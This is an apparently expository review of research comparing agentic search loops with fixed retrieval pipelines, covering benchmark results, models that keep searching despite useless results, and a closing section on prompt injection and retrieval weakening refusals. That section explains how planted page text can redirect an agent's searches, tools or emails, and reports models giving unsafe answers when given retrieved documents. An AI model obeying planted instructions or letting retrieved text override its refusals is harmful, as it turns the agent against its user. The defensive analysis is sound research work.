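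These are the results for rewriting the query:

| System | FiQA | Natural Questions | FEVER | Grammar forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 45.3 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Pipeline, always rewrites | 43.5 | 43.9 | 81.1 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Agent, rewrites if it chooses | 43.2 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 44.3 | 55.6 |

Most of the agent's average lead comes from Natural Questions. On the other three datasets, the agent averages 56.9 and the pipeline 55.8. On FiQA and the grammar forum, searching with the user's original wording scored higher than both. The forum's documents are themselves questions, so turning a question into a hypothetical answer may make it resemble them less.

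The two systems also had different rewriting instructions. For every dataset, the pipeline's instructions asked for a passage answering the question, while the agent's specified the kind of text to imitate, such as a longer factual statement for FEVER. Some of the agent's lead may come from better-suited instructions rather than from its freedom to choose.

In the third stage, the pipeline reranked its results, while the agent could only search again:

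| System | FiQA | Grammar forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 45.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| Pipeline with reranker | 49.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Pipeline with reranker and rewriter | 51.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Agent | 43.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 |

The agent searched again on only about 10% of queries, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. The score also covers only the agent's last query, so a useful document from an earlier search did not count. A designer could put a reranker behind an agent's search tool, as Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest. The gap of 5.6 points is therefore better evidence that rerankers help than that agents perform worse.

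### Final answers and their cost

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared how often the two systems' final answers were correct only on FiQA. They used four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, and had another language model judge the answers. With the three larger sizes, the pipeline answered 90.9%, 93.7% and 95.5% of questions correctly, compared with 87.3%, 91.0% and 91.8% for the agent. With the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the agent answered 58.4% correctly, compared with 51.4% for the pipeline.

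The agent cost more. On average it took in 3.3 times as many tokens as the pipeline, wrote 1.9 times as many, and took 1.5 times as long. These are the averages per query for the largest Qwen3 model in the test, with 32 billion parameters:

| Dataset and system | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA, pipeline | 1,743 | 1,695 | 62.6 |
| FiQA, agent | 4,766 | 1,866 | 93.8 |
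| Grammar forum, pipeline | 862 | 1,109 | 43.9 |
| Grammar forum, agent | 3,359 | 1,636 | 101.9 |

The three-turn limit kept the agent's history short, so the ratio of input tokens would be higher in longer runs.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3 date from 2025. By late 2026, developers were training models much more heavily to use search tools, so a current model might search again more often and more usefully. The agent also had little to gain on these questions. They have between one and three relevant documents each on average, and the retriever can usually match those documents to the query directly. Choosing queries after seeing results helps most when one document contains the words needed to find the next.

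### Historical archives in Taiwan

*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with much newer models. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 5 to write answers, and both used the same retriever, which merges word-matching and dense rankings and then reranks the results. The main test had 120 open-ended questions about 46,709 government documents from the Ming and Qing periods, each with one document identified as its evidence.

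The pipeline turned the question into several queries, sent them together and gave the model the 15 best passages. The agent wrote its own queries, received five passages per search and decided when to stop. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, relevance and faithfulness to the retrieved text. It compared the answers with reference answers that Claude Opus 5 had written from the right documents.

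The agent averaged 4.21 and the pipeline 4.12. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.27, so the true difference could slightly favour either. On 102 further questions with definite answers, the agent got 98 right and the pipeline 94, a difference that could also be due to chance. Without any documents, the same model averaged 2.31 on the main test. Searching the archive with the pipeline raised that average by 1.81 points, about twenty times the difference between the pipeline and the agent.

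The averages are similar, but the two systems' scores differ greatly on individual questions. The agent did better on 41, the pipeline on 44, and they tied on 35. Always picking the better answer would give an average of 4.45. GPT-5.5 reached 4.36 by choosing between the answers based on their cited evidence, but this requires running both systems on every question.

On 18 questions, the agent missed the right document in its first search but found it in a later one. Its average lead on these was 0.54 points, which accounts for nearly all of its overall lead. On the other 102 questions, the two systems were about 0.01 points apart. But the selection of the 18 favors the agent, because it leaves out questions on which the agent kept searching and never found the document.

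One question concerned an edict relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month. The indexing software had split the relevant document into two passages, and only one contained the date and the edict. The pipeline kept one passage per document to avoid duplicates, but it kept the wrong one, so the model concluded that no such record existed. The agent found the same unhelpful passage on its third search, then put the date back into its query and found the right passage on its fourth. The agent scored 5 and the pipeline scored 1. A designer could fix the rule about duplicates in minutes, but only after learning that it caused a problem.

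Another question asked how much customs revenue the government had actually transferred to Fujian province. The correct answer, after two deductions, was 340,000 taels (a tael was a unit of silver). On its second search, the agent looked for the total amount allocated instead of the final actual total, and found a separate, later transfer. It added three transfers together, answered 1,100,000 taels, and stopped. Each figure came from a genuine document. The pipeline had sent several versions of the original question at once, and its 15 passages included both the right document and another that confirmed it. The pipeline scored 4.75 on this question and the agent scored 2.

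### Questions built to need long searches

Researchers at OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025 to test searches much longer than these. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. One question gives clues about a US state, such as population growth of 2.1% and the year its governor married, and asks for the state's official bird. Checking a proposed state takes a few searches, but the clues barely indicate which state to check first.

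People wrote the benchmark's questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's makers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve them. Access to a search tool was therefore not enough to answer them in early 2025. However, the makers selected questions that these systems failed, so the systems' poor results partly reflect that selection.

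Current models solve most of the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model from September 2026, lists these scores:

| Model | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

Both companies have since released stronger models. OpenAI announced one in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses a different search benchmark, WANDR, on which the new model scores 82.1% and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 68.7%.

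BrowseComp scores measure the combined effect of the model, the search engine, the harness and the state of the web on the day of the test, with no fixed pipeline for comparison. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting, so the models may have used very different amounts of computation. A model that searches the open web may also find the benchmark's answer key.

### Separating the retriever from the model

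*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a version of BrowseComp that runs without the live web. The team had OpenAI's o3 look for web pages that supported each known answer, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking the pages. For 830 questions, the pages fully supported the answer. The team then added pages that looked relevant but weren't, making a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each question has about six evidence documents on average.

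Fixing the collection made it possible to change the retriever and the model separately. The table compares BM25, a classic word-matching retriever, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense one. Every search returned the beginning of each of five documents.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with dense retriever | Evidence found with dense retriever | Searches with dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
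| Search-R1, 32B version | 3.9% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 21.1% | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |

Replacing BM25 with the dense retriever added 14 points for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4.1, so the stronger model depended somewhat less on the retriever. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with the dense retriever. GPT-5 also made one or two fewer searches per question with the dense retriever.

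When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the right documents instead of having it search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. Nearly all of the difficulty is therefore in finding the evidence rather than reading it. They take this as a sign of how much a perfect retriever could achieve, but supplying the documents also removes the need to write good queries, so the gain reflects the limits of both the retriever and the model's searching.

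Their data also allow a rough comparison between one search and many. When they ran the dense retriever once on each complete question, its top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents and its top 100 contained 47.7%. GPT-5 wrote its own queries and ran roughly 22 searches, each returning five documents. Those searches returned about as many results in total as the single search's top 100, but found 79.0% of the evidence documents.

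The smaller gpt-oss-20B found only 49.3% with 24 searches, so its loop did about as well as one long list of results from a single query. The gain from a loop ranged from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote the queries. The larger figure may overstate the advantage over a good pipeline, which could have split the question into its clues and searched for each one.

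A collection of 100,000 documents is also much easier to search than the web. When Chen, Ma and colleagues enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the dense retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%.

### More searches and better searches

In Chen, Ma and colleagues' results, models that searched more tended to be more accurate. Raising a single model's effort setting also increased both its searches and its accuracy. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B made about two searches per question and answered 13.4% correctly, compared with about 24 searches and 34.6% at high effort.

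*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern among six newer models, all given the same harness, documents and dense retriever. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33 searches and answered 38.0% correctly.

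Across the six models, accuracy correlated strongly with the share of the evidence a model had found (0.99) and only weakly with the amount of text in its context at the end of the run (0.16). Six models are too few for much confidence in either figure, but comparisons on the same question also link finding evidence to accuracy. On 366 questions, some models found a document containing the answer and others did not. Those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The 2.2% figure suggests that these models rarely answered such questions from memory.

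The two patterns are compatible. A model that searches only once or twice can't follow a long chain of clues, so its first additional searches help. All six of the newer models searched far more than that, and beyond that point a long run often means the model is failing to find anything. When the models disagreed about a question, the ones that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average, but stopping the others 14 searches earlier wouldn't have made their answers correct.

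### What the comparisons mix together

Models differ so much that an agent running a new model will usually beat a pipeline running an old one, whichever design is better. Ferrazzi and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of final answers by using the same models in both systems, as did the Taiwanese history study. Even then, a model may suit one harness better than another. In the tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38% of questions, mostly because its history outgrew its context window. About 11% of its search requests also failed because they were in the wrong format for the harness.

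Tools can also affect accuracy. When Chen, Ma and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open complete documents instead of seeing only their beginnings, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. If an agent had this tool and the pipeline it was compared with received only short passages, that gain of about eight points would be wrongly attributed to the loop.

Computation is harder to equalise. The effort settings of gpt-oss-20B change how long it reasons as well as how often it searches, so its improvement from 13.4% to 34.6% can't be credited to searching alone. Extra computation can help even without search. In the original ReAct tests, a majority vote over 21 answers the model gave from memory beat the search loop on HotpotQA. A fair test would give the pipeline as much computation as the agent, to use on more queries or several draft answers, for example.

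The pipeline and the agent in the Taiwanese history study also received different numbers of passages. The pipeline always received 15. The agent searched only once on 52 of the 120 questions, so it answered those from five passages, but on the rest it could receive more than the pipeline did. The average difference of 0.09 points combines both groups of questions.

Both direct comparisons also change feedback and control together. The pipelines fixed their queries before retrieving any results, while the agents could both use earlier results and choose their next step. Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent searched again on only about 10% of queries, so their study mostly measured the model's control over whether to search and how to word the query, and it provides little evidence about feedback. In the Taiwanese case of the missing edict, feedback clearly helped, but a loop set by its designer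 to always reword the query and search four times might have found the same passage.

Comparing three systems with the same model, retriever, tools and token budget would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of model control. The first would send several queries at once, the second would run a loop scheduled by its designer, and the third would let the model control the loop. The first two would differ in feedback, and the last two in whether the model controls the loop.

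The older FLARE and Stop-RAG experiments come close to the second half of that test. In both, controlling the decision from outside the answering model worked better than prompting a model to make it, but the prompted models had little or no training in making that decision.

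## Whether models change course when results are bad

A reason-and-act loop lets the model replan, but its next step may depend little on what its searches return. It might reword its query every time, or answer after six steps regardless of the results. It replans on evidence only if different results would have led to a different action. A single run can't show this, because it contains only one set of results. An experimenter has to change the results, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's next action changes.

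### A search tool that fails on schedule

In an experiment of this kind, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from HotpotQA, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which hold the facts needed. The models worked in the ReAct format and could search, look up a keyword or answer. They were allowed eight actions per question, including the answer.

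The code made the source fail by replacing a search result with a paragraph from another question's collection. The source followed one of six schedules: it worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked for two results and then failed. Because the source recovers in some schedules but not others, a model that always gives up at the first useless result, or never gives up, does badly on some of them.

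The experiment also recorded whether each model rated its results useful or useless. After a result came back, the code copied the conversation and asked the model for its rating in the copy. It then discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the run.

The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, a 7B version of Search-R1 and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

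### Separating the evidence from the clock

When a source fails from the start, a model can answer more often after four or five useless results than after one or two without reacting to those results. The number of useless results grows with the number of steps, so a model that always answers at its sixth action would pass a test based on this comparison.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared different histories at the same step. Their time-matched contrast is

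Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

averaged over decisions after three to six results. They left out the last action, since any model has a reason to answer then.

Suppose a model has received four results for the opera house question. In one set of runs, all four were about something else. In another, the second was Utzon's biography and the last two were useless. If the model answers at that step in 30% of the first set and 10% of the second, the contrast is +0.20. A model that decides when to answer only by counting steps would answer equally often in both sets and score zero. In simulations, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on the simpler test and 0 on this one.

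A negative contrast may be reasonable, because a model that has already retrieved Utzon's biography has more to base an answer on. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of each further useless result separately from the effect of an earlier useful one.

### Accurate judgments, little action

Every model whose judgments the experiment recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most didn't act on those judgments. After five such judgments in a row, five of the seven models gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

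Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest case of a model that keeps searching when results are bad. On 284 questions, it rated its search results useless five times in a row. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of them right. Without that intervention, it answered only one of the 284, incorrectly. On one question, it recalled partway through that "Barlow" was in a band, which was enough to answer, but it kept searching until the end.

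The three smallest models had little reason to persist after five useless results. Answering at that point would have succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, compared with at most 7% for what they actually did. Their own estimates of their chances don't explain the persistence either. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it rated answering immediately as the better choice.

None of the four open models had a positive contrast without help. For the three smallest, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points.

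The scoring did favour stopping, though, because a wrong answer was penalised no more than no answer. Haiku had 114 right answers and 170 failures. The initial instructions also didn't mention the limit of eight actions, so the models had no particular reason to hurry. A user who needs a sourced answer might prefer a report that the search tool has failed, which would count as wrong in this experiment.

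### What instructions change

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models more information. The table shows the time-matched contrast for the four open models.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a count of the actions left | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
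| Permission, the count and a price for each search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Permission and a rule to answer after five useless results in a row | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| A running count of its own useless judgments | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| The five-result rule, enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Instructions affected when the models stopped much more than what they stopped on. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often answered too soon. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

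When given a count of the actions left, the three smallest models did answer, but mostly on the last action. When the limit rose from eight actions to sixteen, they typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They searched a failing source about twice as often and did no better.

The written rule partly worked for two of the four models. The running count is perhaps the most surprising failure, because the model was given its own verdicts and their total at every step and still didn't stop in response.

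A model can get more answers right without responding to the evidence it finds. Telling Haiku that each search had a price raised its average success over the six schedules from 51.8% to 66.3%, higher than the 61.1% it reached under the enforced rule, but it answered nearly every question regardless of the evidence. Some of the difference came from a fix for formatting errors that only the price runs included. If only correct answers matter, a model given a well-chosen deadline or price can do as well as one that weighs its results. However, the deadline has to suit the task, and the model will use all the time it is given.

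### Letting the harness decide

Under the enforced rule, once five results in a row are judged useless, the harness removes every action except answering. The model no longer makes the decision, so the contrast has to be positive. Average success is more informative, and it rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. When the limit doubled, the models still answered at the same step, except Qwen2.5-7B, which often answered before the rule applied.

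The rule worked about as well with a simple check in place of the model's judgment. The check marked a result as useless if it contained less than a quarter of the question's main words. This was enough because a paragraph from an unrelated question is easy to spot. The page about Peter Hall would pass the check because it is about the Sydney Opera House, and a model that misidentified Hall as the original architect would also rate the page useful.

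A fixed rule can also give up too soon. When the source recovered only after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. A designer who doesn't know how often a real search tool recovers can't be sure that five is the right number. Without the rule, these models did better because they happened to keep going, though they had no reason to expect a recovery.

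### Stronger models and trained searchers

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Most of its judgments were missing from the records, so the comparison uses when the source actually failed. At the same step, Sonnet 5 answered 12 percentage points more often when the source had failed from the start than when it had failed only from the third result onward (95% interval, 5 to 18).

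Sonnet 5 still wasn't reliable. With the rule enforced, it reached five useless judgments in a row on 65 of its 100 questions with a permanently failing source. Without enforcement, it ran out of actions on 29 of those 65, whereas Haiku had done so on 282 of 284. Enforcing the rule raised Sonnet 5's success rate on the failing source from 40% to 51%, but the gain across all six schedules was small enough to be due to chance.

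Search-R1, which was trained to search, still had the problem, even though its training data included HotpotQA questions. When its source was failing, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. It was no more likely to answer when the failure lasted longer. It also judged 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgments would have been a poor guide to whether the source was working. Later training methods penalize needless searching, which addresses how much a model searches but not whether it detects that a source has stopped working.

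Turning on reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop sooner but did not make it better at distinguishing sources that would keep failing from those that would recover. When the source kept failing, the model answered 97% of questions, compared with 11% with reasoning mode off. When the source was going to recover after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered before seeing a real result 47% of the time.

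### Repetition in longer runs

Eight actions give a model little chance to change its plan. Liu and Zhu studied six models in much longer runs on BrowseComp-Plus, with real search results. They counted a query as a repeat if it shared at least 85% of its words with the previous one. Models that repeated queries more were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

Six models are too few to establish much, and repetition was rare. The least accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, repeated itself on 5.0% of its moves, and the others on 1.5% or less. When different models tried the same question, repetition was associated with failing to find the answer document, but it had no further link to wrong answers after accounting for the evidence found. Repetition therefore looks more like a symptom of a stuck search than the main cause of failure.

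Trying a new query did not guarantee success. GLM 5.1 and gpt-oss-120b switched to a largely different query about equally often, on 47.5% and 46.6% of moves, but GLM 5.1 was the most accurate of the six models. The two differed in whether their new queries found anything.

Depending on the model, between 77% and 94% of searches added no new evidence. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but on average their last useful find came at most seven searches later than in successful runs. The models mostly used the extra searches on queries that weren't working.

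Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, found a similar pattern in two versions of Search-R1 and one of AutoRefine, a related model that condenses its results as it goes. They classified each query by how it differed from earlier ones in the same run. The models added or removed words mainly in the first few searches, then tended to alternate between a substantially new query and an exact copy of an old one.

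The pattern was nearly the same with a plain word-matching retriever as with a stronger one that reranked the results. Pezzuti and colleagues conclude that a model's capacity and training shape its search behaviour more than the quality of the results does. Models may still respond somewhat to worse results, since the 7B Search-R1 made 18% more searches on HotpotQA and 27% more on a large set of web questions with the weaker retriever, though it made much the same kinds of moves. All three models are small. The 7B model also averaged fewer than two searches per HotpotQA question, so the patterns in later searches come from a minority of unusually long runs.

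### When every document gets worse

A natural collection contains good and bad pages in unknown proportions. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the collection with a language model that wrote one document for each query. This let them control the share of documents that were relevant, factually correct or from a credible-looking source. Twelve systems answered 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus under seven combinations of these settings, with up to 100 searches per question.

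The systems based on GPT-5 generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at high reasoning effort. Most of the smaller models trained to search barely changed. Averaged over the three kinds of degradation, the cost of text and searches for a GPT-5-nano run at medium effort was 3.5 times as high with entirely bad documents as with perfect ones, while AutoRefine's cost stayed the same.

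A model can keep searching without recovering from bad results. When every document was irrelevant, no query could succeed, so a model without the answer in memory should eventually have declined to answer. The GPT-5 systems tended to decline at low effort, but at high effort they were more likely to search until they reached the limit. Search-R1 usually answered anyway, and its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

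As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, SpiqaDR, a 3B model trained to search scientific papers, showed a gap between noticing bad results and acting on them. On HotpotQA, nearly all the sampled reasoning steps mentioned that the documents were irrelevant. Across both sets of questions, the model declined to answer more often (38.0%, up from 8.5%), but it also gave more wrong answers (52.2%, up from 30.5%).

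Some systems adjusted their queries to the problem they faced. GPT-5-nano put exact phrases in quotation marks in about 30% of its queries when the documents were good and about 50% when they were irrelevant. The GPT-5 systems asked for a particular website or publication more often when the sources looked untrustworthy, and less often when the documents were irrelevant. A fixed habit of rewording wouldn't produce different changes for different faults.

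### Settling too early

A model can also fail to change course because it accepts the first passable result. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' comparison, the agent seldom searched again, and when it did, about half of the documents stayed the same. They infer that models rarely reconsider a decision. That may be right, but some of the agent's first searches had presumably found enough, so it had no need to search again.

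*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested early stopping where a better option definitely existed. Models shopped in nine simulated online marketplaces for the one product that best met a user's request. Each task had a neutral version and one where the site favoured other products, for example with sponsored placements or fees that appeared late, but the products and their true prices were the same in both. Across five families of models, the share of runs that ended with the best purchase fell from 78.6% in the neutral version to 17.3% in the other.

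In the hardest tasks, the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs on the neutral site but in none of the 50 runs on the site that ordered results for its own benefit. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Stopping there is reasonable when a site puts the best matches first, but the model didn't allow for the possibility that this site used a different order.

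Late information also caused trouble. In another test, the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the same family, still bought the misleadingly priced product in 35 of 60 runs.

Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol a harness in which it wrote down the user's requirements before starting and could call a checking tool. The tool required it to use what it had seen to justify that its search was complete. With both additions, its success rate on the hard tasks rose from 0% to 80%. It reached 67% with the checking tool alone, and 13% when it was instead instructed to search broadly and verify before buying. Each percentage is based on 15 runs, but the differences are large.

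Zhang and colleagues' harness controlled when the model stopped, while this one let the model decide and gave it a way to review that decision. Designers can therefore sometimes improve stopping decisions without taking control from the model. But the approach requires a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the same harness on easier tasks.

### Cases where models do recover

Models recover more readily when they have a clear alternative. In another test, Zhang and colleagues offered a second search tool that always worked, but the instructions described it as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions. It answered 59.7% correctly, compared with 2.7% when it had no second tool. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by that point on only 17% of questions and answered 5.0% correctly. The models that switched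 usually did so after the first useless result, which is sensible when the alternative has few drawbacks.

Agents have also recovered from bad results when searching real documents. In the Taiwanese history study, the agent found the missing edict by putting a date back into its query.

Liu and Zhu describe two runs on a BrowseComp question about a US state's official bird. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states and capitals against the clues and dropped the ones that didn't fit. After 37 searches it reached Idaho and correctly answered mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country and settled on Uttarakhand, in India. It then reinterpreted every remaining clue to fit and named a Himalayan bird. It made 38 searches, so it had almost the same opportunity to change course as Kimi K2.6. However, GLM 5.1 is the more accurate model overall, and on another question it succeeded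 with 37 searches where Kimi K2.6 failed with 90.

### How far the results carry over

The strongest evidence that models ignore their own judgments comes from small models and artificial failures. A paragraph from an unrelated question is an unusually obvious bad result, while real search tools more often return pages that are outdated, incomplete or nearly right. When Zhang and colleagues used paragraphs on the right topic that lacked the answer, the four open models were slightly less sure that the results were useless. After judging results useless five times, they answered on 2% to 23% of questions, which is still low but less extreme than with unrelated paragraphs.

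Stronger models do better on the same tests. Haiku almost never stopped by itself, whereas Sonnet 5 stopped on more than half of the comparable questions. Both ran without extended reasoning, although people usually turn it on when they use the strongest models for difficult research. In the smaller version of the simulated shop, a high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 51.7% to 90.0%. The same setting scored zero in the large shop, so improvement on a manageable search doesn't guarantee improvement on a long one.

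None of the controlled experiments tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Their close predecessors answer around 90% of BrowseComp questions, which a model that always stuck to its first line of search could hardly do. But a model can reach the answer either by learning from each failure or by making many varied attempts, and accuracy scores don't distinguish the two. Current models probably change course much more often than the 7B and 8B models did, but it is still unknown how often bad results are the reason. Given the failures of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, designers can't safely assume that a model will notice a failing search and act on it.

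## What an open search path does to safety

In the replanning experiments, a model failed if its next step didn't depend on what its searches returned. That dependence becomes a weakness when a stranger wrote a page the model retrieves, because a model that changes course in response to evidence may also do so in response to planted text.

### Text that redirects a search

A language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish between them. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content the model will process to make it do something its user didn't ask for.

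In a single-pass pipeline, a planted page can affect only the answer. If it ranked among the top passages for the opera house question, it could lead the model to give a false date or leave out a source. It couldn't make the system run another search, because the code has no step for one. In a reason-and-act loop, the same page can also influence what the model searches for next, which page it opens and when it stops. If the harness offers other tools, such as one that sends email, the page can influence their use too.

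Designer-scheduled loops fall between fixed pipelines and loops the model controls. IRCoT uses the model's latest sentence as its next query, so a planted page could direct later searches to the wrong subject. But every step would still search the same collection, and the code would still stop after eight steps. If the model also chose the next step, hostile text could affect that choice too.

An agent also reads more pages on a longer run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one page in 1,000 contains planted instructions. A pipeline that reads five pages has a 0.5% chance of reading such a page, while an agent that reads 160 has a 15% chance.

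Reading more can help against pages that are merely false, though. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents by feeding them unreliable search results. These misled GPT-4.1-mini in 90.5% of cases in what the paper calls a search workflow, 77.8% when the model called a search tool itself, and 57.4% in a deep-research design. The deep-research design seems to have done better largely because it searched more. When the tool-calling and deep-research designs had to make the same number of searches, tool calling could be safer.

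The most common failure was trusting the search results uncritically, and the resulting answers could still look helpful. An agent that keeps searching may find a page that contradicts the false one. Further searching protects less against planted instructions, because an agent that obeys them at step 3 may never compare sources.

### Committing to a plan before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They argue that once the model has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. Training models to resist injections and filtering out suspicious text make attacks harder but don't guarantee that they will fail. Asking the user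 to confirm each action should work in theory, but tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

One of their designs is a strict form of plan-then-execute. The model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any outside data, and the system carries out only those calls. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan is to read the calendar, then send one email to the boss's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or call another tool, but it can still change what the email says, because the body comes from the calendar.

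The same limits would apply to a three-step plan for the opera house question. A planted page could name the wrong architect, and the next search would look up that person. But the page couldn't make the system add a fourth search or open the user's mail.

The plan also can't change when a legitimate page contains something unexpected, such as the 2011 merger in the earlier run, so this defence gives up the main advantage of model control.

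Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns in all. The table shows what four of them would mean for a search system.

| Design | What it protects | What a search system would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | Results can't influence the model at all | Any use of one result to choose the next search |
| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes the list of actions before reading | Results can't add an action or swap one for another | The ability to respond to surprises |
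| Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each document, and another step combines the outputs | One document can't affect how the system reads another | Most connections between documents |
| Dual model: one model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Untrusted text never reaches the model that has the tools | The planning model's view of what the pages say |

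The last two designs work only if the system restricts what the reading model can pass on. For the final hop of the opera house question, the code could accept only a four-digit year from the reading model. A planted page could then cause a wrong year, but it couldn't pass on an instruction. Search-o1's condensing step lacks this protection because it passes free text into the main reasoning, and that text could include a planted instruction.

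Even if the user approves a plan, web pages may still influence which steps the system takes. Google's research product, for example, can revise an approved plan after reading web pages.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their designs can't handle arbitrary tasks. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on the current class of language models. A fixed plan may do little to limit a product that looks up facts in a few known places, but it would limit open-ended research much more.

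### Retrieval weakens refusals even without a loop

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training seems less effective in agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models are often more likely to comply with such requests as agents than as chatbots. But a search agent differs from a chatbot in at least two ways, because it reads retrieved text and controls its own steps.

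Retrieved text can by itself weaken a model's refusals. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without a fixed search of Wikipedia that returned five paragraphs. Eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% of the questions unsafely without retrieval and 9.2% with it.

Only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. When the set was safe, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time, and these cases made up 81.8% of its unsafe answers. The model sometimes turned harmless information to a harmful use, and sometimes added dangerous details from memory despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is unlike the situations in which the model learned to refuse. Even a single document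 could noticeably change its behaviour.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up best, with unsafe answers rising only from 0.3% to 0.7% when the documents were safe. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but partly because it was bad at the task, refusing 22.2% of a set of harmless questions. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the differences between them suggest the problem depends heavily on how developers train a model.

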